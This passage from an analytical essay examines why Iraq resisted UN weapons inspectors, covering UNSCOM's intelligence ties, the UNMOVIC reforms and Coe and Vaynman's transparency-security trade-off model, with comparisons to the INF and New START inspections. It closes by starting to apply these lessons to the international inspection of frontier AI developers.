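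Their suspicion came partly from having been too trusting before. Kenneth Pollack recalled in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that when he started at the CIA, its technical analysts thought Saddam was much further from a nuclear weapon than inspectors later found. Then in 1995 Iraq revealed a larger effort to put germs into bombs and warheads than the UN had suspected. Iraq was finally telling more of the truth, but the CIA's reviewers found that the disclosure had strengthened the West's picture of Iraq as an efficient deceiver.

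Politicians took the same lesson from the chicken farm, and Vice-President Dick Cheney said it should remind everyone that defectors often revealed more than inspections did. Pauly thinks this misreads the episode, because Iraq itself handed over the documents once it believed its secrets were out. Before the 2003 war, the White House published a timeline that presented the whole record of inspections as a "repeated pattern" in which Iraq accepted them unconditionally and then demanded conditions.

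The chapter *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of how American intelligence missed the end of Iraq's nuclear programme, puts more of the blame on Washington. It argues that the CIA focused on the little that was still unknown about the programme and neglected the much larger part that the IAEA had dismantled. It says that after years of treating Iraq as the leading "rogue state", officials never considered that inspection might have succeeded. It also cites Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, as writing that the Clinton administration did not want Iraq to be found in compliance. Duelfer was in a position to know, and his claim fits what ministers were telling Saddam.

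It was reasonable to suspect Iraq after four years of lies. But a refusal to open an SSO office was weak evidence that Iraq had weapons, since Saddam would probably have refused whether or not he had them. Evidence from factories, imports and missing materials was better, because it would have differed depending on whether Iraq had weapons. Some of that evidence looked incriminating. In early 1998 UNSCOM's experts unanimously found that Iraq had not given enough information about its missile warheads or about VX, a nerve agent.

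Saddam misread the Americans too. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that he knew the state of his own weapons and assumed the United States did too. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* also reported that he greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy. If he believed this, he would have had trouble seeing that his refusals looked like guilt, and would naturally have concluded that inspectors who kept asking about weapons wanted something else. Some Iraqi scientists had also taken the inspectors' questions about discrepancies in the weapons accounts for a ruse, so they were surprised when a former American inspector tried to settle those discrepancies with them after the invasion.

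### How much of the resistance did spying cause?

Spying cannot explain how the resistance began. Iraq denied having a biological programme before UNSCOM's first inspection, and by February 1992, four years before the scanners came into use, UNSCOM was reporting that Iraq rejected long-term monitoring. American intelligence was already supplying tips by then, but Iraq was hiding the remains of real weapons programmes and would have hidden them even from inspectors with no ties to intelligence services.

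Fear of spying explains much more of Iraq's resistance from 1996 on than before. It is probably the main reason Iraq fought so hard over palaces and SSO offices, where it seems to have had no weapons. The timing is also suggestive. The Washington Institute dates the renewed stonewalling to February 1996, the same month UNSCOM's inspectors started using the scanners, according to one press account. But Iraq could have reacted this way without knowing about the scanners, because Saddam's guards could see that the inspectors were now interested in the guards themselves when UNSCOM's teams arrived at the gate.

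American policy towards Saddam made this dangerous. If the United States had been content to leave him in power, he would have had much less to fear from a CIA technician who knew his guards' radio frequencies. The secret collection increased the danger, and the presence of Americans like Ritter made it obvious, but sending every intelligence officer home would not have removed it, because UNSCOM would still have been sharing its findings with a government that wanted Saddam overthrown.

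Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This claim is too strong. It relies partly on thin evidence that the CIA used inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. It also leaves out the reason Saddam's ministers gave most often in the conversations Pauly quotes, which was that cooperation brought Iraq nothing.

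That second reason grew stronger, while sanctions became easier for the government to bear. In February 1998 the Council more than doubled the amount of oil Iraq could sell to pay for food and medicine. That October the US Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official American policy. The Act came too late to have caused the break in August, but it must have confirmed the Iraqi leaders in their view by the time they stopped the remaining inspections.

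Fear of spying was therefore probably a contributing cause of the final break, not the main one. Iraq's two demands in August 1998 fit this fairly well. It wanted UNSCOM reorganised, which would have answered its complaints about American and British influence, and it wanted the embargo lifted. The UN could have met the first demand by changing the commission's staff, but only the Security Council could lift the embargo, and Washington opposed that.

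## What changed after the disclosures, and did it win Iraq's cooperation?

The disclosures came too late to have driven UNSCOM out of Iraq. Butler withdrew his inspectors on 16 December 1998, and the first newspaper reports appeared on 6 January 1999, eighteen days after the bombing ended. By then Iraq had also refused to let the inspectors return. According to Arms Control Today, it said after the air strikes that it would discuss the return of international monitors only once the Security Council had lifted sanctions. Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, blamed the bombing for Iraq's refusal. The United States and Britain had justified the strikes with an UNSCOM report that the Council had not yet discussed, and Iraq then rejected any further cooperation with the commission.

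The disclosures hurt UNSCOM by weakening its support outside Iraq. Until January 1999, governments that supported UNSCOM could blame Iraq for the breakdown and ask for the same inspectors to return. That became very hard once American officials had admitted part of what Iraq alleged. At an October 2002 press conference, published as the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, former UNSCOM biological inspector Jonathan Tucker said that the news of American spying, together with reports of how closely Butler worked with the Clinton administration, had "lost the public relations war for UNSCOM". The commission's chances of returning were already poor in December 1998, and it had none left by the spring.

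Security Council members also disagreed about what inspections were for. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before sanctions ended. Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring to stop Iraq from rearming, and Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. Butler had critics on the Council even before the spying reports. On 4 February he announced that he would not seek another term when his ended in June.

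### The Amorim panel

On 30 January the Council set up a panel, chaired by Brazil's ambassador to the UN, Celso Amorim, to work out how inspectors could return. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, including Charles Duelfer, so it was hardly hostile to the inspectors. The panel met for a week in February and another in March. Between the two sessions, the *Washington Post* published its story about the camera relays.

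The panel's report, which Amorim (1999) sent to the Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, does not mention American spying. But several of its recommendations look like answers to it:

- The UN should employ inspectors directly wherever it could and limit its use of experts whom governments lent free of charge, so that the inspectorate had "a clear United Nations identity".
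- Intelligence should flow to the inspectors and not back to the governments that supplied it, and nobody should use the monitoring for any purpose but the Council's.
- The UN should buy new monitoring technology independently and have qualified people maintain it.
- The UN and the IAEA should be able to draw their own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures.

The panel also proposed merging the search for old weapons with the monitoring of industry, two tasks UNSCOM had kept separate. It thought the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes were gone and that the search might be reaching a "point of impasse". The new system would be, if anything, more intrusive than UNSCOM's. The Acronym Institute saw this as a bargain in which the Americans and British would get tough inspections and the other permanent members would get an end to UNSCOM.

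Iraq was not a party to that bargain. The panel wrote that no system could work without Iraqi acceptance, and that how to obtain this was "the fundamental question before the Security Council". It did not suggest that better staffing rules would be enough to secure it.

### Resolution 1284 and Blix's rules

The Council did not agree on a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, until 17 December 1999, and Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained. The resolution, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, gave UNMOVIC the same rights of access as UNSCOM but included new wording on staff. The Council asked for "suitably qualified and experienced personnel, who would be regarded as international civil servants", bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter and "drawn from the broadest possible geographical base". Article 100 forbids UN staff to seek or take instructions from any government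 and commits governments not to try to influence them.

The resolution also changed what Iraq could gain. If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days after the new monitoring was fully running, the Council intended to suspend most civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time, but it did not define full cooperation. Each renewal would need a new Council decision, which any permanent member could veto. An adverse report from the inspectors would end the suspension within five working days unless the Council decided otherwise. Iraq therefore had even less assurance of lasting relief than under Resolution 687, which had at least promised to lift the ban on its oil, not just suspend it. The Council also removed the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell under UN control, without requiring it to admit inspectors.

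Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, became UNMOVIC's executive chairman in March 2000. His organisational plan, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), turned the panel's principles into staffing rules. The UN would pay the staff, and UNMOVIC could take experts on loan only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

UNSCOM had generally accepted whomever governments sent, but UNMOVIC would train outside specialists first, put them on a roster and give them UN contracts when it needed them. The head and senior staff of its planning division would choose each team's members and propose a chief inspector to Blix.

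Under the plan, secret information from governments could enter UNMOVIC only through Blix or a single office. The official in charge of that office would assess the material and share it only with Blix and people he named. Blix explained the reasons in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today. He had the impression that UNSCOM had received intelligence through many channels and that different groups had handled it. At UNMOVIC, governments would decide how widely their information could be shared, but they would get nothing in return. "We are not in the intelligence-trading business," he said. The mandate was to look for weapons, not for "where Saddam Hussein is". He thought it conceivable that some UNSCOM staff had held two jobs, and said that if he found anyone at UNMOVIC working for another agency, he would "throw them out".

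These rules dealt with most of what UNSCOM had knowingly allowed. They would have barred Ekéus from sending recordings of Iraqi radio traffic to three governments for decoding, and inspectors from attending debriefings with American and British analysts after a mission. They did less to prevent deception. A technician on a UN contract could still secretly have a second employer, and Blix did not say how he would find out. He also said that he was "not exactly sure what UNSCOM did" and saw no need to investigate it. He conceded that UNMOVIC would have to tell intelligence services what interested it, and its questions could reveal a good deal about what inspectors had seen.

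### Iraq's refusal, 1999 to 2002

Iraq would not let UNMOVIC in. Ritter reported in June 2000 that Iraq's stated reasons were that it regarded the new body as a repackaged UNSCOM and would settle for nothing less than the lifting of sanctions. The first complaint was at least partly about spying. But Iraq turned UNMOVIC down without testing any of its rules, which suggests that the rules were not its main concern.

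In June 2001, according to RFE/RL, Blix told reporters that Iraq had so far simply assumed that sanctions "would crumble". This was a reasonable gamble because Iraq could already sell as much oil as it could pump, although the UN controlled the proceeds, and three of the Council's five permanent members had declined to vote for the resolution.

Iraq changed its position on 16 September 2002 and announced that it would accept inspectors without conditions. The United States was by then openly considering an invasion. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) credited the change to appeals from Kofi Annan and Arab states and to pressure from the United States and others. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and gave inspectors a new right to interview Iraqis in private, abroad if necessary. Inspections resumed on 27 November,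 almost three years after the Council created UNMOVIC.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

By mid-February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice, according to *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). The sites included military camps, private houses and the presidential sites that Iraq had disputed with UNSCOM. Iraq opened all of them, almost always promptly. Blix had about 100 inspectors in the country, part of a staff of about 250 people from 60 countries.

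Blix also said that in no case had he seen convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew a team was coming. A panel of former inspectors had judged that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections truly surprised Iraq. The comparison somewhat favors UNMOVIC, because UNSCOM's veterans had years of evidence to review and Blix had been at work for eleven weeks. Before the war, the White House maintained that the SSO was still tracking the inspectors' vehicles, equipment and direction of travel.

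Iraq kept accusing the inspectors of spying. On 6 January 2003 Saddam Hussein said on television that they were doing "pure intelligence work". According to RFE/RL (2003), he objected that they drew up lists of Iraqi scientists, asked workers questions with a hidden purpose, and took an interest in army camps and lawful arms production. He also accused Washington of pushing the inspectors beyond their mandate, according to VOA's *Saddam Accuses UN Weapons Inspectors of Spying* (2003). UNMOVIC and the IAEA both denied the spying charge, and Blix told the Council that Iraq knew it was false.

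Saddam was describing things inspectors do openly, and Resolution 1441 entitled them to the scientists' names. Some Iraqi complaints were absurd. When five inspectors went sightseeing at a mosque, took off their shoes and chatted with their hosts, Iraq protested that the visit was an unannounced inspection. The remark about army camps is harder to dismiss, because any description of an Iraqi barracks now had an obvious military use. On the day of the speech, Britain announced that it was sending an aircraft carrier to the region, and The Independent reported that the United States expected to have 100,000 ground troops there by the end of the month.

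Iraq also resisted U-2 flights and private interviews, but it made concessions on both as the invasion approached. The table is based on Blix's three briefings, the last of which is Blix (2003), *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*.

| | 27 January | 14 February | 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U-2 flights** | Iraq would not guarantee the plane's safety without extra conditions | UNMOVIC planned to start the following week | The U-2 and a French Mirage were flying |
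| **Private interviews** | UNMOVIC had asked 11 people; none had agreed | Three people had agreed | 10 of 38 people had agreed, seven of them in the past week |
| **Al Samoud 2 missile** | UNMOVIC had asked Iraq to stop test flights | Experts found that its range broke the 150-kilometre limit | Iraq had destroyed 34 under supervision |

The U-2 flights changed less than the other inspection arrangements. UNMOVIC used the American plane on much the same terms as UNSCOM had. American analysts presumably saw whatever it photographed, so Iraq had reason to resist the flights weeks before an expected war.

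Fear of foreign spies probably explains less about why people refused to be interviewed alone. They often asked to have an Iraqi official present or to tape the conversation. Blix suggested they wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike, which points to fear of their own government.

Iraq was much less helpful about the past. Its declaration of December 2002 ran to some 12,000 pages, but Blix judged that it contained no new evidence that would settle the open questions about Iraq's old weapons. From late January 2003 Iraq offered more, including the names of people who said they had taken part in the secret destruction of 1991. Blix was still asking for more months of work when the UN withdrew his staff on 18 March. He said afterwards, in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, that the Iraqi authorities had helped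 them leave.

### Was it the rules or the threat?

The timing suggests that the threat of invasion did more than UNMOVIC's rules to win Iraq's cooperation. The rules were written by April 2000, but Iraq admitted no UNMOVIC inspectors for more than two years afterwards. It agreed to admit them when refusal had come to mean invasion, and it conceded the most in the last weeks before the invasion began. Blix told the Council on 7 March that he had met far fewer difficulties over access than UNSCOM had, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". According to the United Nations, some Council members said that day that the latest disarmament steps had happened only because of the threat.

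Threats had also worked on Iraq before anyone reformed the inspections. In February and November 1998, under threat of air strikes, Iraq agreed to deal with UNSCOM, including its Americans, but both times the cooperation soon broke down. The threat in 2002 was larger, and it made keeping inspectors out the surest way for Saddam to lose power. He still had reason to fear what they might learn, perhaps more than ever with an army gathering in Kuwait.

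The new rules may still have helped. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, from June 2003, Blix said he had found it hard to understand why Iraq once quarrelled over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty. He suspected pride, and he had told his staff from the start not to humiliate or provoke the Iraqis. He was defending his own methods, but his explanation fits small disputes like that one better than large ones such as access to presidential palaces, which Iraq would not have granted because inspectors were polite.

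The reform probably affected the Security Council more than it affected Iraq. Russia, France and the Arab states could urge Iraq to accept UNMOVIC without asking it to readmit the commission that had brought in American listening equipment. The Council's unanimous vote in November 2002 would have been harder to get for UNSCOM. This is conjecture, since nobody sought such a vote for UNSCOM, but Blix thought the Council had far more influence over Iraq when its members agreed.

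Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, warned at the October 2002 press conference that a threat would work only if Iraq believed both that refusing inspections would bring an invasion and that accepting them would prevent one. Iraq could easily believe the first, but it had much less reason to believe the second, because senior American officials kept saying that inspections were bound to fail and that Saddam had to go. Iraq cooperated anyway for sixteen weeks. Nobody knows whether it would have continued after the troops went home.

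### Did the reform cost UNMOVIC experience and information?

Critics in Washington thought the UN had weakened the inspectors to please Iraq. In *Disarming Iraq*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2002) called UNMOVIC "UNSCOM-Lite". He argued that choosing people for their nationality would produce inferior inspectors, and quoted UNSCOM veterans who expected "a team of rookies". He also argued that staff who owed their jobs to the UN would want to report success, that plans would leak to the Iraqis because there would be fewer Westerners and weaker vetting, and that UNMOVIC would have no direct access to governments' intelligence.

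About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the spring of 2000, taking their experience with them, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. But Blix said most of those who left had gone when the work in Baghdad collapsed at the end of 1998, so the reform was not the main reason. Some governments wanted him to keep none of the old staff, but he refused because he needed people who remembered the files. By January 2003 he expected to have about 350 trained experts available soon, though few of them can have had much practice at searching a country against its government's wishes.

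The warnings that inspection plans would leak and that inspectors would clear Iraq too easily look weaker. Blix saw no sign that Iraq knew his plans. He also did not seem eager to declare success. In January 2003, with war in prospect, he told the Security Council that Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament "even today".

Phillips was also wrong to expect that UNMOVIC would go without intelligence. Blix reported in February that governments were giving him increasing amounts of it. One tip led to a scientist's home that held about 3,000 pages of documents, many about enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to places with nothing forbidden. In March he was still short of good leads, and told the Council that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

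If the Iraq Survey Group was right, no agency could have told Blix where the chemical stockpile was, because it no longer existed. Agencies may give more when they get something back, but dropping the one-way rule would not have changed that. UNSCOM's closer relations with intelligence services had not led it to hidden weapons in its later years either. Blix pointed out in June 2003 that UNSCOM had done the vast majority of its destruction before the end of 1994, and that what it eliminated afterwards was plant and equipment rather than weapons.

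## When does fear of spying make a state refuse inspection?

Iraq opened its palaces in late 2002 because keeping inspectors out had become more dangerous than letting them in. A state with no army gathering on its border is freer to refuse. Coe and Vaynman based their account of Iraq on a general theory of when such a state will refuse. They start from what they call the *transparency-security trade-off*, meaning that access wide enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy.

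They express this as a mathematical model. In it, a state can turn inspectors away even when both sides would gain from a deal.

### The game

In the model, an inspecting state, A, and a host state, B, are arguing over something worth 1 in every period. Both discount the future by a factor of δ per period, so the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

In each period A moves first. It can take a "costly action" that ends the game, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, help for a coup or its own arms build-up. Otherwise it offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can try to arm in secret. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may or may not detect the attempt, and B can try again.

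| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state gives the next period compared with this one (between 0 and 1) |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
| τ_c, τ_o | A's chance of detecting an attempt when B is closed, and when B is open |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | Value of conflict to A and to B while B is closed and unarmed |
| W_o^A, W_o^B | The same while B is open and unarmed |
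| W_n^A, W_n^B | The same once B has newly armed |
| V_c^A, V_c^B | What A and B can expect if there is no deal and B stays closed |
| V_p^A, V_p^B | What A and B can expect once A has caught B cheating and punishes it |
| S | What the two save by keeping a deal: 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B |

When B is closed, A has only its satellites, spies and intercepts. If B opens up, A's chance of detection rises from τ_c to τ_o. Opening up may also make conflict more valuable to A and less valuable to B, because A now knows where to strike or whom to recruit. This second effect creates the trade-off.

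Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B closes to avoid giving A an advantage if they fight, rather than to hide the arming, since A already knows that B will arm.

### The two conditions for a deal

In a deal with inspections, B stays open and does not arm, and A gives B a larger share in return. Proposition 3 of the article states that such a deal is possible only if two inequalities both hold. The first is:

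> δ(λ + τ_o(1 − λ))S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B)

If this inequality holds, B won't arm secretly while the inspectors are there. The left side is what B risks by trying, since it loses the benefits of the deal if the attempt succeeds and so becomes known (probability λ), or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τ_o(1 − λ)). The right side is B's incentive to arm, which is the chance of success times the gain from being armed instead of punished, minus the cost. The inequality sets a minimum for τ_o, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

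The punishment depends on what A has learned. If A would now rather fight than go back to having no deal (W_o^A > V_c^A), it attacks while B is still open, and the punishment values V_p^A and V_p^B are W_o^A and W_o^B. Otherwise the two states go back to having no deal, and the punishment values are V_c^A and V_c^B.

The second inequality is:

> 1 + δW_o^A − k + δ(λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

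This inequality covers the two ways to break the deal openly. A could attack in the next period, using what the inspectors saw. B could shut the inspectors out and then arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, which passes before either can act. If these two options together are worth more than the whole dispute, no division can keep both states in the deal. Since W_o^A rises with openness, the inequality sets a maximum for τ_o, the security requirement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

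The proof in the appendix gives the same conditions. It divides the second by δ and has V_p^A where the article has W_o^A. That matters only if A has no wish to exploit what it sees, and in that case the first condition is the stricter one anyway. (The proof also misprints B's punishment value once, as W_o^A instead of W_o^B.)

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. They call this "remarkably counterintuitive", because people usually blame failed arms control on the fear of cheating. In the model, a deal that needs inspectors fails only when the access they need is itself dangerous to B.

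### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the model. With δ at 0.9, the dispute is worth a total of 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds half the time. While B is closed, conflict is worth 6 to A and 3 to B, so it destroys 1. Once B has armed, conflict is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. A detects nothing while B is closed.

With these numbers, the two states end up in conflict unless they make a deal, and they cannot make one without inspectors. A would leave B at most 4, but B could get about 4.39 by accepting that offer and secretly trying to arm.

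Now suppose full openness moves an amount *a* of the value of conflict from B to A, and partial openness moves a proportional share. The table shows what happens at full openness, when A is certain to detect an attempt.

| | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value if it attacks | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Most that a deal can leave B | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| B's value if it arms secretly | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.74 |
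| B's value if it expels the inspectors and arms | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | Yes | No |

When *a* is 0.1, a deal is possible at any chance of detection between about 0.86 and 1. When *a* is 0.3, A will attack unless it keeps at least 6.3. That leaves at most 3.7 for B, which is less than B can get by cheating.

When *a* is 0.3, B can't make a deal possible by offering less access, even though that would reveal less. The second condition limits the chance of detection to about 0.37, while the first requires 1.11, which is impossible. With these numbers, no deal is possible once *a* exceeds 0.125, an eighth of what a conflict would destroy. That threshold is specific to this example, but it shows that inspections can ruin a deal without giving away a decisive advantage.

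### Secrets kept in the same place

Some weapons need closer inspection than others. A battleship takes years to build in an open dockyard, so between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without any inspectors. A small item is much harder to check if a state can make it quickly, in many places, and with civilian equipment.

The danger of that inspection depends mostly on what else the inspectors will see. Coe and Vaynman ask which of a state's other secrets are "colocated" with, or kept in the same place as, whatever the agreement limits. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making that material into bombs. To check the first, inspectors visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants. To check the second, they might have to search many military bases, where they would also see conventional weapons and defences. Similarly, the 2015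 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

How much secret information inspectors learn also depends on the host state. They learn little that an enemy could not find out anyway if the country has a free press and private firms own the relevant sites, but much more if the government keeps most things secret and the army runs the factories.

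A state may refuse inspection to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not to know. The First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about France, their ally, finding out as well as their enemies, because France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

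In 1959 the Soviet Union was refusing inspectors at home, but it accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where they would see none of its other military capabilities. This showed that it did not object to inspection on principle. Democracies have refused inspection for similar reasons. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite in the appendix, in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. It did so even though the Soviet Union had just turned out to have an enormous germ-weapons programme.

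*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) developed the idea into a way of comparing technologies. It compares them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by "integration", meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors looking at a widely used technology will see many things unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to have the worst prospects in the "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

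### How well does the model fit Iraq?

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the minimum access the United States needed in Iraq was high because banned weapons would have helped Iraq a great deal, Iraq still had the scientists to make them, and American intelligence had missed most of its nuclear programme before 1991. The maximum access Iraq could safely allow was low because the SSO handled both Saddam Hussein's protection and any secrets about weapons, so inspectors searching for weapons could also learn how he was protected.

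Other scholars, including Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman disagree, saying that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site and that the Iraq Survey Group later did this at modest cost. The comparison is weak because the Iraq Survey Group worked in an occupied country after Saddam's government had fallen, when no host state could refuse it access.

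The model also assumes that both players know all the values, including how dangerous openness is for B. A would therefore understand why B was refusing. Most American officials did not understand why Iraq was, so the model can explain Iraq's behaviour better than Washington's reaction to it.

A second assumption is that A can give B enough to keep it in a deal. In the example, B needs about 3.89 out of a possible 4, even if the inspections leak nothing. If A cannot deliver that much, B has no reason to comply. Pauly's explanation, that Iraq had no hope of sanctions relief, therefore fits the model as a case where Coe and Vaynman's assumption fails.

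They also consider handing the inspections to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. That would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the third party to find violations and keep everything else to itself. UNSCOM did not keep everything else to itself. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise say that a third party's usefulness depends on its ability to keep each state's secrets.

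### Rivals that did inspect each other

The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to cases like this, in which both states can arm and inspect. A deal then requires the trade-off to be mild for both.

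Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles under negotiation travelled on trucks and could move at night. So in the 1980–83 talks the Americans proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials later realised that they would have to admit Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let the Soviets into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspection altogether.

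The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the SS-25, which remained legal. Because the two had identical first stages, American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its canister and reveal little else. The Soviets watched it closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

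Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised Soviet divisions. The politicians outvoted him because they had concluded that the army was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment and that inspections would hardly affect the balance of power.

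The inspection protocol, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces, was full of limits:

- Inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty documents. Inside them they could search only spaces and containers big enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages, or its launcher or support equipment.
- Each side could reject people on the other's list of inspectors.
- The host examined all equipment on arrival and impounded anything unconnected with the inspection.
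- Inspectors on short-notice visits could not use their own cameras. Their escorts took the photographs they asked for, and each side kept a copy.
- A short-notice visit involved at most ten inspectors and lasted 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed.

Up to 30 inspectors could also live beside one missile plant in each country and check what came out. They could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site with their escorts' permission, but only for leisure. UNSCOM's inspectors, by contrast, had the right to go anywhere in Iraq and use their own radios.

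According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States carried out 851 inspections over thirteen years and the Soviet Union and its successors 540. The treaty was less intrusive than the total of 1,391 suggests, because yearly quotas allowed each side only 185 short-notice inspections in all. In many of the others, inspectors confirmed the opening declarations, watched missiles being destroyed or checked that a base had closed. Each side carried out all 60 of the short-notice inspections it was allowed in the first three years, according to a history on the FAS website.

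New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover each one first, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The treaty did not provide for permanent inspectors at factory gates. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, according to FAS's *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

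Those inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia suspended them, saying travel restrictions imposed over its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The American government denied this, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty, citing "hostile Western actions". The treaty expired in February 2026. Six months later Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not discussing a replacement.

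The limits on access made both treaties easier to accept, and nuclear deterrence probably helped. An American who learned the layout of a Soviet missile base could not easily use it to bring down the Soviet government, whereas a floor plan of Saddam's quarters might have helped someone kill him. But the rules of New START were the same in 2022 as in 2012, so they cannot explain why Russia stopped accepting them. The war had changed the relationship and made anything an inspector might see at a Russian base more useful to Russia's enemies.

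### Objections to the model

The model's main weakness is how easily it can be fitted to events such as the end of New START, by saying that the war raised W_o^A. Nobody can observe what conflict would be worth to a state after an inspection, so scholars tend to infer it from what governments said and did. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off over INF missiles went from severe to mild, but the change came when Mikhail Gorbachev was reversing Soviet policy on much else, so a sceptic could say that "mild" just describes a leadership that had decided it wanted a treaty. Egel and Vaynman accept that the trade-off depends on each side's own idea of what it must keep secret, and that such ideas change.

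Some evidence dates from before the outcomes were known. In 1951 the CIA was already trying to work out whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more from mutual inspection. In the INF talks, the two sides were still disputing verification less than a month before the signing, after they had settled which missiles to ban. Public statements are less reliable. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident the Soviets would refuse and take the blame.

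States also refuse inspection for reasons other than fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), which applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that politicians decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and that opponents of an agreement can exploit whatever uncertainty remains. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors to police.

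Coe and Vaynman reply that without the trade-off, governments could have adopted whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious side wanted. This reply holds for sceptics who really are worried about cheating, but someone who opposes the agreement for other reasons can always ask for more monitoring.

Finally, the theory rests on few cases. The article covers Iraq, the negotiations between the world wars and a handful of Cold War talks. Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but they are still few. Vaynman and Volpe later examined 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to agree limits on almost all of those in the dead zone. This broadens the support for the theory, but Vaynman worked on both studies, and the second compares technologies rather than governments.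 It offers little evidence about how a ruler in Saddam's position, afraid for his own life, would respond to a particular set of inspectors.

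## How far does a frontier AI developer resemble the sites Iraq protected?

A *frontier AI developer* is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models. Its research offices resemble those of the SSO, because inspectors could hardly check anything there without seeing other secrets. Its data centres are more like the Soviet missile factory that the Americans monitored with a sensor at the gate.

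### What the inspectors would check

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, but several proposals describe what one would do. To make a model, a developer runs a training program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This *training run* produces the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

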